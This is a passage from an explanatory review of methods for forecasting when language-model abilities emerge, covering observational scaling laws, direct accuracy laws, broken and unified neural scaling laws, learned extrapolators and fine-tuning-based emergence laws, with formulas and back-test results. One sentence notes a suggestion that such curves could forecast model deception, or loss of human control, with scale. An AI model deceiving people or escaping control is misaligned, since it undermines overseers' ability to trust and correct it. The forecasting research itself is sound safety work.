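Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced loss with a measure of general ability that they calculated from benchmark scores. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. All were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

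Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which alone accounted for nearly 80%, was a weighted average of all the tests. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. A model's general ability G is its position on these three scales. An observational scaling law, as Ruan and colleagues call it, connects G to compute and to the target score:

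G = θ · log C + ν

Score = h / (1 + e^(−(β · G + α)))

The values of θ and ν differ from family to family, and describe how efficiently each one turns compute into ability. The ceiling h and the values of β and α are the same for all families. Substituting the first equation into the second gives every family its own S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Within most families, the first component of G did rise almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. (An R² of 1 would mean a perfect line.)

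The Pythia models, all trained on the same text, show why G is useful when the target score is flat. Between the 70-million and the 12-billion-parameter model, compute grew by a factor of about 170, but MMLU scores stayed between 24% and 27%, about what guessing gives. Over the same range, HellaSwag scores rose from 27% to 70%, so G can rank these models even though their MMLU scores are nearly the same.

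To calculate G for a model, someone has to train the model and test it on the other benchmarks. The second equation can then predict its score on a new task, but from those benchmark results rather than from compute and data. To forecast the score of a model that does not exist yet, the forecaster also needs the first equation, fitted to smaller models in the same family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

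### The test on abilities once called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and held out the other 30, the largest of which was trained with 75 times as much.

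For word unscrambling and Persian questions, this cutoff left mostly weak models in the fit. For arithmetic it was too high, because many of the smaller models already had almost perfect scores, so the researchers lowered it to a quarter of its value, about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. They also removed GSM8K from the tests used to calculate G, since a model that can solve school mathematics problems can presumably do simple sums.

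The held-out models followed the predicted S-curves closely on all four tasks. Curves fitted to training compute or model size did much worse. Ruan and colleagues conclude that they could often forecast the rise from models whose performance was "only slightly above random". The method was less accurate on transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, a task Wei had cited as an example of a sharp bend in the loss itself. The curve predicted the general rise but not its exact shape, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests a similar skill.

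A researcher who has already seen the results can choose a cutoff that makes a method look good. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues repeated the fits with many cutoffs, holding out between 5% and 60% of the models, and also tried dividing the models by accuracy on the task instead of compute. Predictions from general ability had lower overall error than those from compute or model size in seven of eight such comparisons. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model of the time. The curves still predicted the newer models' scores well on the four tasks.

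This is good evidence that at least some emergent abilities depend smoothly on the same general ability as ordinary benchmarks. The evidence about compute is weaker, because the researchers extrapolated across the 75-fold gap already knowing how each large model had done on the other tests. Scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval remove much of the uncertainty about what a model's training achieved.

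### Fitting the score directly to compute

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues, mostly at Apple, challenged the idea that a forecast needs an intermediate step at all. They argued that errors in predicting the loss carry over into the score, where the link function can magnify them. Instead, they related a benchmark's accuracy Q directly to training compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. This is OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates on code, except that Krajewski and colleagues took the logarithm of the overall accuracy instead of averaging logarithms over problems. Their forecast converts directly into an ordinary score, but it has a weaker theoretical basis, since a mixture of easy and hard questions need not follow the same curve as a single question. The researchers present the law as an empirical regularity that they cannot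 yet explain.

The direct law also gives an S-curve when Q is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is steepest at 37%, whereas a standard sigmoid from 0 to 1 is steepest at 50%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. They estimated the guessing score from ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, rather than assuming it was exactly one in four or one in two.

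The experiments used 130 training runs, with up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion training tokens. Three-quarters of the training text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. For the main test, the researchers kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

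Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.7 on ARC Challenge. GSM8K had the largest error, at 5.6 points. On LBPP, a set of difficult coding problems, the error was 1.5 points, but the scores were so low that this amounted to 13% of the actual value.

The researchers then compared four methods on models above the same cutoff of 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Two of the methods had two steps, first predicting the loss on the correct answers and then converting it into accuracy.

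| Method | Average error (points) | Average error relative to the actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct curve with one break | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight-line link | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, S-shaped link | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The direct methods had less than half the error of the two-step methods. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating over the two steps, because loss predicted accuracy well when they tested that step separately. The two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so part of the gap existed before any extrapolation. The direct methods were also less sensitive to the choice of cutoff, while the two-step methods needed data from larger runs before their predictions were reliably within 10% of the actual scores.

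The comparison has limits. The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but it gives the direct law's figure as 1.5 points here and 2.0 points elsewhere. The 6.7-fold extrapolation is also short compared with the thousandfold one that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The curve with one break did better than the other direct method on six of the twelve benchmarks, which gives some support to researchers who prefer such curves to sigmoids.

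For developers who depart from 20 tokens per parameter, Krajewski and colleagues offer a second version, modelled on the 2022 loss law:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

They fitted it to runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters, and tested it on runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and on all runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they used. The average error was 1.8 points. For HumanEval, the published constants are A = 2,985, α = 0.3745, B = 1,341 and β = 0.3002. With these constants, a 50% pass rate at 20 tokens per parameter requires about 37 billion parameters, 750 billion tokens and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 20 billion parameters could reach the same score with about 1.8 trillion tokens and a third more compute. Both models would use more compute than the largest run in the experiments, which used 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

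These constants apply only to one mixture of training data. When the researchers trained similar models on C4, a collection of web text, the law still worked for general knowledge and language tasks. But on code and mathematics, the models stayed at chance at every scale tested, up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A curve fitted to the first mixture would have wrongly predicted a rise in these scores. A two-step forecast can go wrong in the same way if it relies on the loss on general text, which keeps falling even when the model learns nothing about code from that text.

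Both versions assume that accuracy eventually reaches 100%. Allowing for a lower ceiling reduced the error on some tests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the error fell from 1.5 points to 0.2. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, it fell from 1.7 points to 0.3, but the fitted ceiling was 51%, which the researchers consider unlikely to be right. All the models in that fit had scored far below any plausible ceiling. A curve can therefore predict the next few scores well even if its ceiling is badly wrong.

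### Models already past the threshold

The main objection to all these methods is that most of the fits include models that have already started to improve, so most of the forecasts give no advance warning of a rise. Krajewski and colleagues fit their direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They warn that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. They also describe a two-step method by Chen and colleagues (2024) that fits the link between loss and score only after the ability has emerged.

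Ruan and colleagues ran into the same problem with harder tests, such as graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. They had to include larger models in the fit so that enough models scored clearly above chance, and they left out some tests because no open model did well enough on them. General ability keeps rising below the threshold, as it does in the Pythia models, but researchers can learn how much of it a new task requires only from models that have begun to succeed at that task.

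The formula for the S-curve makes the difficulty clearer. Far below the midpoint, it is almost an exponential:

S − c ≈ (m − c) · e^(−k(L − L₀))

A forecaster can estimate the steepness k from weak models' scores only if those scores rise measurably above chance. Even then, the scores cannot determine both the ceiling and the midpoint, because a high ceiling with a distant midpoint produces the same early scores as a low ceiling with a nearer one. The forecaster can solve for the midpoint by assuming a ceiling.

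Ruan and colleagues reply that the start of a rise is often visible if enough models are tested. Earlier studies typically had about five models spread over several orders of magnitude in compute, so a smooth but steep curve could go from its minimum to its maximum between two of them. With dozens of closely spaced models, some are likely to fall where the curve starts to rise. Ruan and colleagues successfully forecast scores on Persian questions and word unscrambling from fits to mostly weak models, which supports this.

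The number of models matters less than the range of abilities they cover. When Ruan and colleagues forecast GSM8K scores, 12 models chosen to cover a wide range worked almost as well as all 47. Random selections did much worse, even with 20 models. Adding more models that score at chance would not help.

The lower bend gives more warning when the curve is shallower and the test is larger. In the invented example, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points near chance, so a score has to be nearly 3 points above 25% to be distinguishable from guessing. A model reaches that level at about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a nineteenth of the compute needed for 60%. If the curve were three times as steep with the same midpoint, the first visible improvement would come at about a third of the compute needed for 60%. A developer who increases compute tenfold between models could then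 see no sign of the ability in one model and a score most of the way up the curve in the next.

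## The view that the fitted curve itself needs breaks

An S-curve starts flat, rises once and levels off. Some researchers think this shape is too rigid for many scaling curves, so they fit a series of connected power laws instead. Each segment is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, and the slope changes at the breaks between segments. The researchers estimate from the data where the breaks lie, how sharp they are, and whether the curve steepens, flattens or turns around at each one.

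### What a plain power law cannot do

Most scaling laws describe an error y that falls as the scale x grows, where x can be compute, parameters or training data. The usual form is y = a + b · x^(−c), with positive constants b and c. Its slope, −bc · x^(−c−1), is negative at every scale, so the error can never rise. The slope also moves steadily towards zero, so the curve is steepest at the smallest scales and flattens as x grows.

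For an emergent ability, the error stays near the level of guessing, then falls steeply, and flattens only later. On linear axes, this curve has an inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts getting shallower. A plain power law has no inflection point, so it cannot fit the whole curve. It also cannot describe double descent, in which the error falls, rises for a while as models grow, and then falls again.

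Both OpenAI and Krajewski and colleagues avoided the first problem by fitting a power law to the logarithm of the score, which gives an S-shaped curve when converted back to the score itself. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) instead replaced the power law with a smoothly broken one. They took the formula from astrophysics, where it describes various physical phenomena.

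### The broken neural scaling law

For a curve with n breaks, the formula is

y = a + (b · x^(−c₀)) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ · fᵢ), for i = 1 to n

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The limit that y approaches at unlimited scale |
| b | The height of the curve on a log-log plot |
| c₀ | The steepness of the first segment |
| cᵢ | The change in steepness at break i |
| dᵢ | The scale at which break i occurs |
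| fᵢ | The width of break i: a small value gives a sharp bend, a large one a gradual bend |

Far below a break, x/dᵢ is tiny, so the bracket is almost 1 and has almost no effect. Far above it, the bracket and its exponent together become (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the steepness of the curve. If cᵢ is negative enough, the error starts to rise, and a second break can turn it down again. The formula is the plain power law when there are no breaks. It has six constants with one break, and each further break adds three.

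For example, take a four-option test on which guessing gives an error of 75% and the best possible error is 5%. The first segment is flat, so c₀ is 0, a is 0.05 and b is the difference, 0.70. Put the break at 10^22 FLOP and let c₁ be 0.5. The curve runs level at 75%, bends downwards around 10^22 FLOP, and then falls as a power law, with the part of the error above 5% shrinking by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. The width f₁ determines how early the bend shows:

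| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy with a sharp break (f₁ = 0.2) | Accuracy with a gradual break (f₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| 10^21 | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| 10^22 | 29.7% | 45.5% |
| 10^23 | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| 10^24 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Both curves reach the same final level, but at 10^21 FLOP a 1,000-question test could detect the gradual rise and not the sharp one.

Caballero and colleagues fit the constants by searching a coarse grid of values and then refining the best candidate with a standard curve-fitting routine. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest few of the models meant for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number whose curve best predicts the results of the models set aside.

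### Back-tests on vision and language tasks

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on a benchmark of scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published in 2022. Each curve shows how error changes with the amount of training data. Caballero's group fitted the formula to the points with less data and scored its forecasts on the points with more. They used the root mean squared logarithmic error, which is the square root of the average of (log y − log ŷ)², where ŷ is the forecast and y the actual value. A score of 0.01 means that forecasts were typically off by about 1% of the actual value.

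The four rival formulas were older scaling laws, which the researchers labelled M1 to M4.

| Formula | What it can describe | Best forecast on vision tasks | Best forecast on language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: power law | A steady fall towards zero | 2.8% | 10% |
| M2: power law plus a constant | A fall towards a limit | 4.2% | 5% |
| M3: M2 with a shifted scale | A delayed fall on a log-log plot, but no inflection on ordinary axes | 9.7% | 10% |
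| M4: a curve between guessing and a limit | An inflection, but no change of direction | 13.9% | 0% |
| Broken law | Inflections and changes of direction | 69.4% | 75% |

The vision tasks test how well networks pretrained on a large image collection classify new kinds of image from a few labelled examples. Some of the broken law's gains on these tasks were large. For one network on ImageNet, with 25 examples per class, the forecast error was 0.142 with M2, 0.033 with M4 and 0.005 with the broken law.

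The language result is based on 20 curves, only ten of which measure task scores. Those ten cover five BIG-bench tasks, each tested once with one worked example in the prompt and once with two, and all use a model with 262 million parameters. The broken law gave the best forecast on seven of them. It did worst of the five formulas on unit conversion with one worked example, where its error was about seven times that of M3. The other ten curves measure the loss of language and translation models, which is usually much easier to forecast than a task score.

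Caballero and colleagues also report some much longer extrapolations, including one of downstream performance at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. Their experiment with addition shows that such a forecast can work only if no sharp break lies between the fitted scales and the predicted one.

### Four-digit addition

Arithmetic was already a standard example of an unpredictable ability, so Caballero and colleagues chose it as a hard test. They trained a very small, single-block transformer only to add four-digit numbers, and varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008. Single runs were noisy, so they averaged over more than 1,000 runs with different random seeds at each dataset size. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

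The averaged curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, where it changed from one power law to a much steeper one. The broken law described this bend well and predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. At 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at the break, the network was already well into its rapid improvement. Little of the curve was left to predict, since the largest training set was only 1.4 times that size.

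To test whether noise was the reason the fit needed so much data, the researchers treated the fitted curve as the truth and generated noiseless points from it, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. They then tried to recover the curve from only the points with fewer examples. Even without noise, an accurate extrapolation needed points up to at least 415 examples, which is about where the break lies. Averaging over more runs can therefore reduce how far past a sharp break the points must extend, but in this case it would not have allowed an accurate forecast from points before the break alone.

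### Sharp breaks and early warnings

Caballero and colleagues drew three conclusions about curves with sufficiently sharp breaks. For a perfect forecast, the largest fitted run must reach some minimum size, even if the number of runs is unlimited. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the fitted data, no current method can predict the curve after it. When the fitted data extend well past a sharp break, the points before it are often useless, and discarding them may improve the forecast.

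The third conclusion has exceptions. In some of the paper's examples, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, and the forecast was still accurate. A single point cannot determine a slope, so the points before the break must have helped determine it.

Under the paper's definition, any curve with at least one break is emergent. This definition is much broader than Wei and colleagues' and covers almost every curve in the paper. A high success rate on these curves is therefore not the same as a high success rate on abilities that smaller models lack. The paper's extreme example is four-digit addition, where the slope changes sharply and by a large amount.

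A fit is more likely to predict a gradual break than a sharp one. Caballero wrote in online comments about the paper that a fit can show when the next break will occur only if that break's f is large enough, and that this takes a very large number of training runs. As the invented test above shows, a gradual break changes the scores well before the curve reaches it, so a fitting routine can use those changes to estimate where the break lies.

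The formula might give warning of sudden changes in a model's behaviour as well as in its skills. Caballero and colleagues suggest in their ethics statement that it could help forecast deception or dishonesty. They also suggest that measures such as how well people can interpret or control a model might improve with scale at first and then get worse. Only a curve that can change direction could describe that pattern.

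A forecaster can estimate f, which sets how sharp a break is, only from data near that break, so nobody can know beforehand whether the next break will be gradual enough to give a warning. A fit that shows an approaching break is useful evidence, but a fit that shows none could mean either that there is no break ahead or that there is a sharp one.

### Unified neural scaling laws

The 2022 formula has a single x, but a developer chooses model size and data separately. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended it to several quantities at once, including parameters, training data, training steps, the number of steps a model takes when answering, and settings such as the learning rate. For parameters N, training tokens D and one break, the central term is

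K = b · N^(−p) · D^(−q) · (1 + (N^r · D^s / d)^(1/f))^(−f)

The exponents p and q are the slopes before the break, and r and s are the changes in slope at the break. The break occurs wherever N^r · D^s = d. This is a straight line on a plot of log N against log D, so the break doesn't occur at a single model size or amount of data. When r equals s, it always occurs at the same product of N and D, and therefore at the same training compute. When r is larger than s, increasing model size by a given percentage brings the break closer than increasing data by the same percentage.

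The complete formula adds further terms around K:

R = K + B · N^(−u) + E · D^(−v)

G = 1 / (1/R + 1/g)

y = a₀ + 1 / (1/(G + H + O) + 1/m)

In the first line, the two added terms are bottlenecks, like the penalties for limited parameters and limited data in the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The second line caps the error at g, typically the error from guessing. When R and g are far apart, the result is close to the smaller one. In the last line, H is the harm from poorly chosen settings, O is the harm from overfitting, a₀ is the lowest achievable error, and m is the cap that the metric itself imposes. Each power law in these lines can have its own breaks.

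The cap can explain a flat start simply. R falls steadily from the beginning, but the score stays nearly flat while R is much larger than g. With a single quantity x, no further breaks and no harm from settings or overfitting, the capped term becomes g / (1 + (x/d)^c), which is an S-curve, or sigmoid, in the logarithm of x. Caballero had written online that sigmoids do not extrapolate accurately, yet the newer formula contains one as a special case.

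To make the best use of a compute budget C = 6ND, a developer chooses the parameter count N and the amount of data D that give the lowest error y. At that point, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in data must reduce the error by the same amount, because otherwise shifting compute from one to the other would reduce it further. Settings that use no compute, such as the learning rate, should be at the value where a small change makes no difference to the error. Caballero and colleagues write these conditions as a system of equations. To start from a target score instead, the developer keeps the same conditions but requires y to equal the target rather than fixing the budget.

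For a law without breaks, one can work out by hand which model size and token count reach a target score with the least compute. In the HumanEval formula of Krajewski and colleagues, this happens when α · A/N^α equals β · B/D^β. For a 50% pass rate, the solution is about 44 billion parameters and 630 billion tokens, or 14 tokens per parameter. This uses only about 1% less compute than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because the required compute changes very little near the optimum. With breaks, the best ratio can change as the budget grows, and a developer needs a computer to find it.

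Caballero and colleagues compared their unified law with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a later version of that formula for repeated data, and three simplified versions of their own. The unified law gave the best forecast in 14 of 23 vision cases (61%) and 8 of 9 language cases (89%). On DeepMind's original Chinchilla data, its error in forecasting the loss was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the Hoffmann formula. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the error fell from 0.021 to 0.011. For models trained on the same text several times, its error was an eighth of that of the repeated-data formula.

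The nine language cases cover loss, LAMBADA and the average score on a group of common-sense tests. They include none of the arithmetic or BIG-bench tasks that made emergence famous, so they do not show whether the law can forecast an ability from models that lack it.

### The sparse-parity test

A puzzle called sparse parity comes closer. The network receives 40 bits and must predict whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even, without being told which four. There are 91,390 possible sets of four, and using only some of the right bits gives no better accuracy than guessing. Neither loss nor error visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps, and then both fall.

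Caballero and colleagues varied the width of a small network and the number of training steps, and averaged over more than 100 seeds for each combination. The unified law accurately predicted the held-out results, including some from runs that were ten times larger in more than one dimension at once. When they varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900, the forecasts were already good with surprisingly few.

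The researchers then repeated the noiseless simulation from the addition experiment and found the same kind of limit. Forecasters can predict what happens past a break only if the fitted runs come close enough to it. With several quantities, the distance that matters is between the region the fitted runs enclose and the nearest part of the break. This gives forecasters slightly more freedom than before, because a small model trained for a long time might come near a break that a large model trained briefly does not, and might cost less. But some runs still have to come near the break, and nobody knows beforehand where the break is in a large language model.

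### Flexible curves and held-out data

A formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to known results is no evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 and therefore judged every formula by its forecasts of held-out points. Their 2026 paper addresses the problem more directly by comparing the unified law with three simplified versions. These are just as flexible as the full law, in that each can approximate any positive continuous function if it has enough breaks, but the full law usually forecast better. It has more structure, such as the rules for how bottlenecks and overfitting combine, and this structure must have improved the forecasts.

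Results from other groups are less favourable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, refitted the 2022 formula to the same benchmark. Its average error over the 72 vision curves was about 0.032 in the original results, compared with 0.042 for M4, but rose to 0.041 in the refit, which removes nearly all of the advantage. On the ten BIG-bench curves, its average error more than doubled, from about 0.007, the lowest of the five formulas, to 0.016, the highest.

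The data and the formula were the same both times, so the difference must come from how each group searched for the constants or chose the number of breaks. This is a practical weakness of a formula with many constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei found many near-equal fits even for the standard power law. Their proposed method for that law calculates guaranteed bounds on the fitting error for whole ranges of constants, so a forecaster can see how many different curves remain plausible. A broken law has more constants than a standard one, and the original eight GPT-3 models are too few to determine the nine constants of a curve with two breaks.

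Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on 192 curves from a large collection of language-model training runs. The broken law had the highest average error of all the methods, 0.100, compared with 0.073 for a plain power law and 0.041 for M4. Its extra flexibility can increase the error when a curve has no turn, but helps when it does. On curves with double descent, the broken law did much better than the older formulas, with an error of 0.047 against 0.091 for M4.

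A test in robotics supports the same conclusion. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models that predict how a scene will change when a robot moves. It fitted four formulas to the prediction errors of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then used the formulas to forecast the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion.

| Formula | Forecast error, real robot (× 10^−3) | Forecast error, simulation (× 10^−3) |
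|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law with a gradually changing exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The broken law halved the error of the plain one, so the curve did bend. But a simpler formula with four constants, L = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C), did even better. Under this formula, the reducible part of the error is a parabola on a log-log plot. With the published constants for the real robot, its slope steepens from about −0.22 at 10^20 FLOP to −0.43 at 10^22. A curve can therefore become steeper with scale without a distinct break.

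The same models also show that a good forecast of a smooth error can miss the point at which an ability appears. None of them managed to push an object towards a target until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which models of several sizes began to succeed. Zholus and colleagues found this threshold by testing the models on the task, since it does not show up in the law for prediction error.

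Some researchers check whether a break improves the fit enough to justify its extra constants. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares simple and broken laws using a statistical criterion that penalises each additional constant. The criterion selected a broken law for the effect of more data and a simple law with a limit for the effect of more parameters. This is a reasonable precaution for a forecaster who cannot hold out many models, although the criterion assesses fit to known data rather than forecast accuracy.

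The name "broken power law" is also used for formulas that don't help with emergence. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses it for a sum of two power laws, L = a + b · C^(−c) + e · C^(−f), which it fits to the loss of language models. It notes that even simplified theoretical models of training need such a form. The faster-falling term dominates at first and the slower one later, so the curve can only become flatter and cannot describe a score that is flat and then improves steeply.

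### Forecasts without a fixed formula

If no single formula suits every curve, a forecaster can train a neural network to extrapolate instead. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, hid the later part of each, and trained a transformer to predict it. Some curves fell smoothly, some had one to three breaks at random places, and some fell, rose and fell again. Given the start of a real curve, the network produces a range of likely values for the rest, whereas the usual formulas give only one line. This method approximates Bayesian inference, with the artificial curves representing what the forecaster believes about scaling before seeing the data.

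The network's average error was 0.028 on the 72 vision curves, 0.027 on the large collection of language-model runs and 0.034 on double descent, lower than the refitted broken law's in all three cases. Training versions of the network on different kinds of artificial curve isolated the effect of the breaks. Adding random breaks reduced the error from 0.038 to 0.032 on the vision curves and from 0.071 to 0.051 on double descent, but made no difference on the smaller language benchmarks. Also adding curves that rise before falling again made forecasts on those benchmarks slightly worse, probably because the real curves there are simple.

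The network's forecast ranges assume that a falling curve will not break again, which matters a great deal for emergence. When the visible part of an artificial curve was falling, Lee and colleagues never placed another break in the hidden part. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unseen break, so allowing for one would make every forecast too vague to be useful. They also note that a flat stretch is ambiguous, because the curve may have reached its limit or may be about to drop.

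*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the artificial curves with real ones. Researchers at New York University trained a network called NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of training data. Each run included accuracy curves for 66 tasks, making 9,504 curves in all. NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the scores over the remaining 80%.

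The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that convert loss into accuracy. The S-curves had an advantage because they were given the true later loss and did not have to predict it. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that takes the earlier scores as input, and the rest came from using the detailed probabilities.

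The researchers gave a broken law the same advantage, but it did not clearly beat the S-curve. It had lower error on four of the ten benchmarks reported separately and higher error on the other six. On MMLU its error was 4.0 points, slightly worse than the 3.9 points from always predicting the average score in the training data. The S-curve had an error of 3.6 points and NeuNeu 2.0. Both formulas' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones, while NeuNeu remained the most accurate method.

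NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates are good. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, versus 63.7% for the S-curves. It worked on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training. So far, they have tested it only on classification tasks, not on tasks where the model writes a longer answer.

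A developer could use such a tool to stop a disappointing run early. It is less suited to deciding whether to start a run, or to warning of an ability in advance, because it needs scores from the first fifth of that run. The developer can therefore make the forecast only once the large model is already in training, and the forecast can extend to no more than five times the training completed so far.

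## The view that models below the threshold must be probed in other ways

Fitting a better curve cannot help when every available model scores at chance. Some researchers therefore measure something else about the same weak models that does vary between them, and use it to predict when the ordinary score will rise. PassUntil, for example, measures very low success rates. Others train the weak models briefly on the task, show them part of the solution, score easy and hard questions separately, or examine the circuits inside them.

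### Fine-tuning models that cannot yet do the task

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task, which means training it further on a small set of examples, moves the emergence threshold towards weaker models. A model that fails the task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt (the few-shot setting) may succeed after fine-tuning, and with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models succeed. They measured how the threshold moves as the number of fine-tuning examples shrinks, and extended that trend to forecast the few-shot threshold.

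Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its developers had released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance, while the larger models rose above chance before their training ended. The researchers fitted their law to the smallest model's checkpoints alone and used those of the two larger models to check the forecast.

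For each test, they fine-tuned six to nine checkpoints on random subsets of the training examples, down to a few hundred. They described the resulting scores with a line that is flat and then rises:

Score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. A is the rate at which the score then improves. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the threshold according to an "emergence law":

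E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, not pretraining tokens, and k, α and C are constants. The researchers fitted all the constants together, giving more weight to the smaller subsets. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which is five for MMLU.

That last step is a long extrapolation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 2.53 nats after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and 2.19 nats after 500. With α = 2, k = 0.01 and C = 1.80, the law fits both values and gives a few-shot threshold of 1.83 nats at five examples. With α = 1 and a different k and C, it fits them equally well but gives a few-shot threshold of 1.51 nats. Results from more subsets, especially small ones, narrow the choice of α.

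Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, a margin that can correspond to a several-fold difference in compute. All four forecasts succeeded when they used every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint. Snell and colleagues then removed the most heavily trained checkpoints one at a time to find out how early they could have made the forecast. The last column of the table shows how far ahead they could still forecast successfully.

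| Test | Forecast threshold (nats) | Actual threshold (nats) | Longest successful reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 |

The forecasts are less secure than their small errors suggest. CommonsenseQA has the smallest error in the table, 0.003 nats, but removing one checkpoint raised it to 0.985. The researchers drew two random samples of examples at each subset size. Using only the first would have put the CommonsenseQA forecast off by 1.557 nats, compared with 0.035 using only the second. The reach of 3.9 on GSM8K comes from a forecast that succeeded with four checkpoints removed, although the forecast with three removed had narrowly failed.

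The stated uncertainty was also too small. Snell and colleagues calculated a range for each threshold that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained the true value on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but not on MMLU or CoLA.

The method did work for a practical purpose, comparing training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different corpus from the first, and its models rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss. Using the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each version, the emergence law correctly predicted which version's models would rise above chance first. The researchers measured both versions' losses on the same outside text to make them comparable.

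### The forecast for APPS

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, that nobody has been able to check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems on the first try, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The researchers fine-tuned all three and forecast that the few-shot score would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. Using a scaling law for the LLaMA 2 family, they estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion.

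The conversion assumes that Meta would again train on 2 trillion tokens of the same data. The 325-billion-parameter model would then need about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.6 times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter one, which is slightly more than the largest extrapolation in the back-tests. Another method of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion parameters. Newer models that solve such problems cannot be used to test the forecast, because they were trained on different data, and LLaMA 2's data was reportedly not chosen with code in mind.

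Snell and colleagues name several limits. Their method forecasts abilities only up to about 4 times the compute, far short of the 1,000 times that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already emerged, and this may not be far enough where the stakes are high. The law may not hold for other architectures or training methods. It may also work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a narrow task may not improve all of them.

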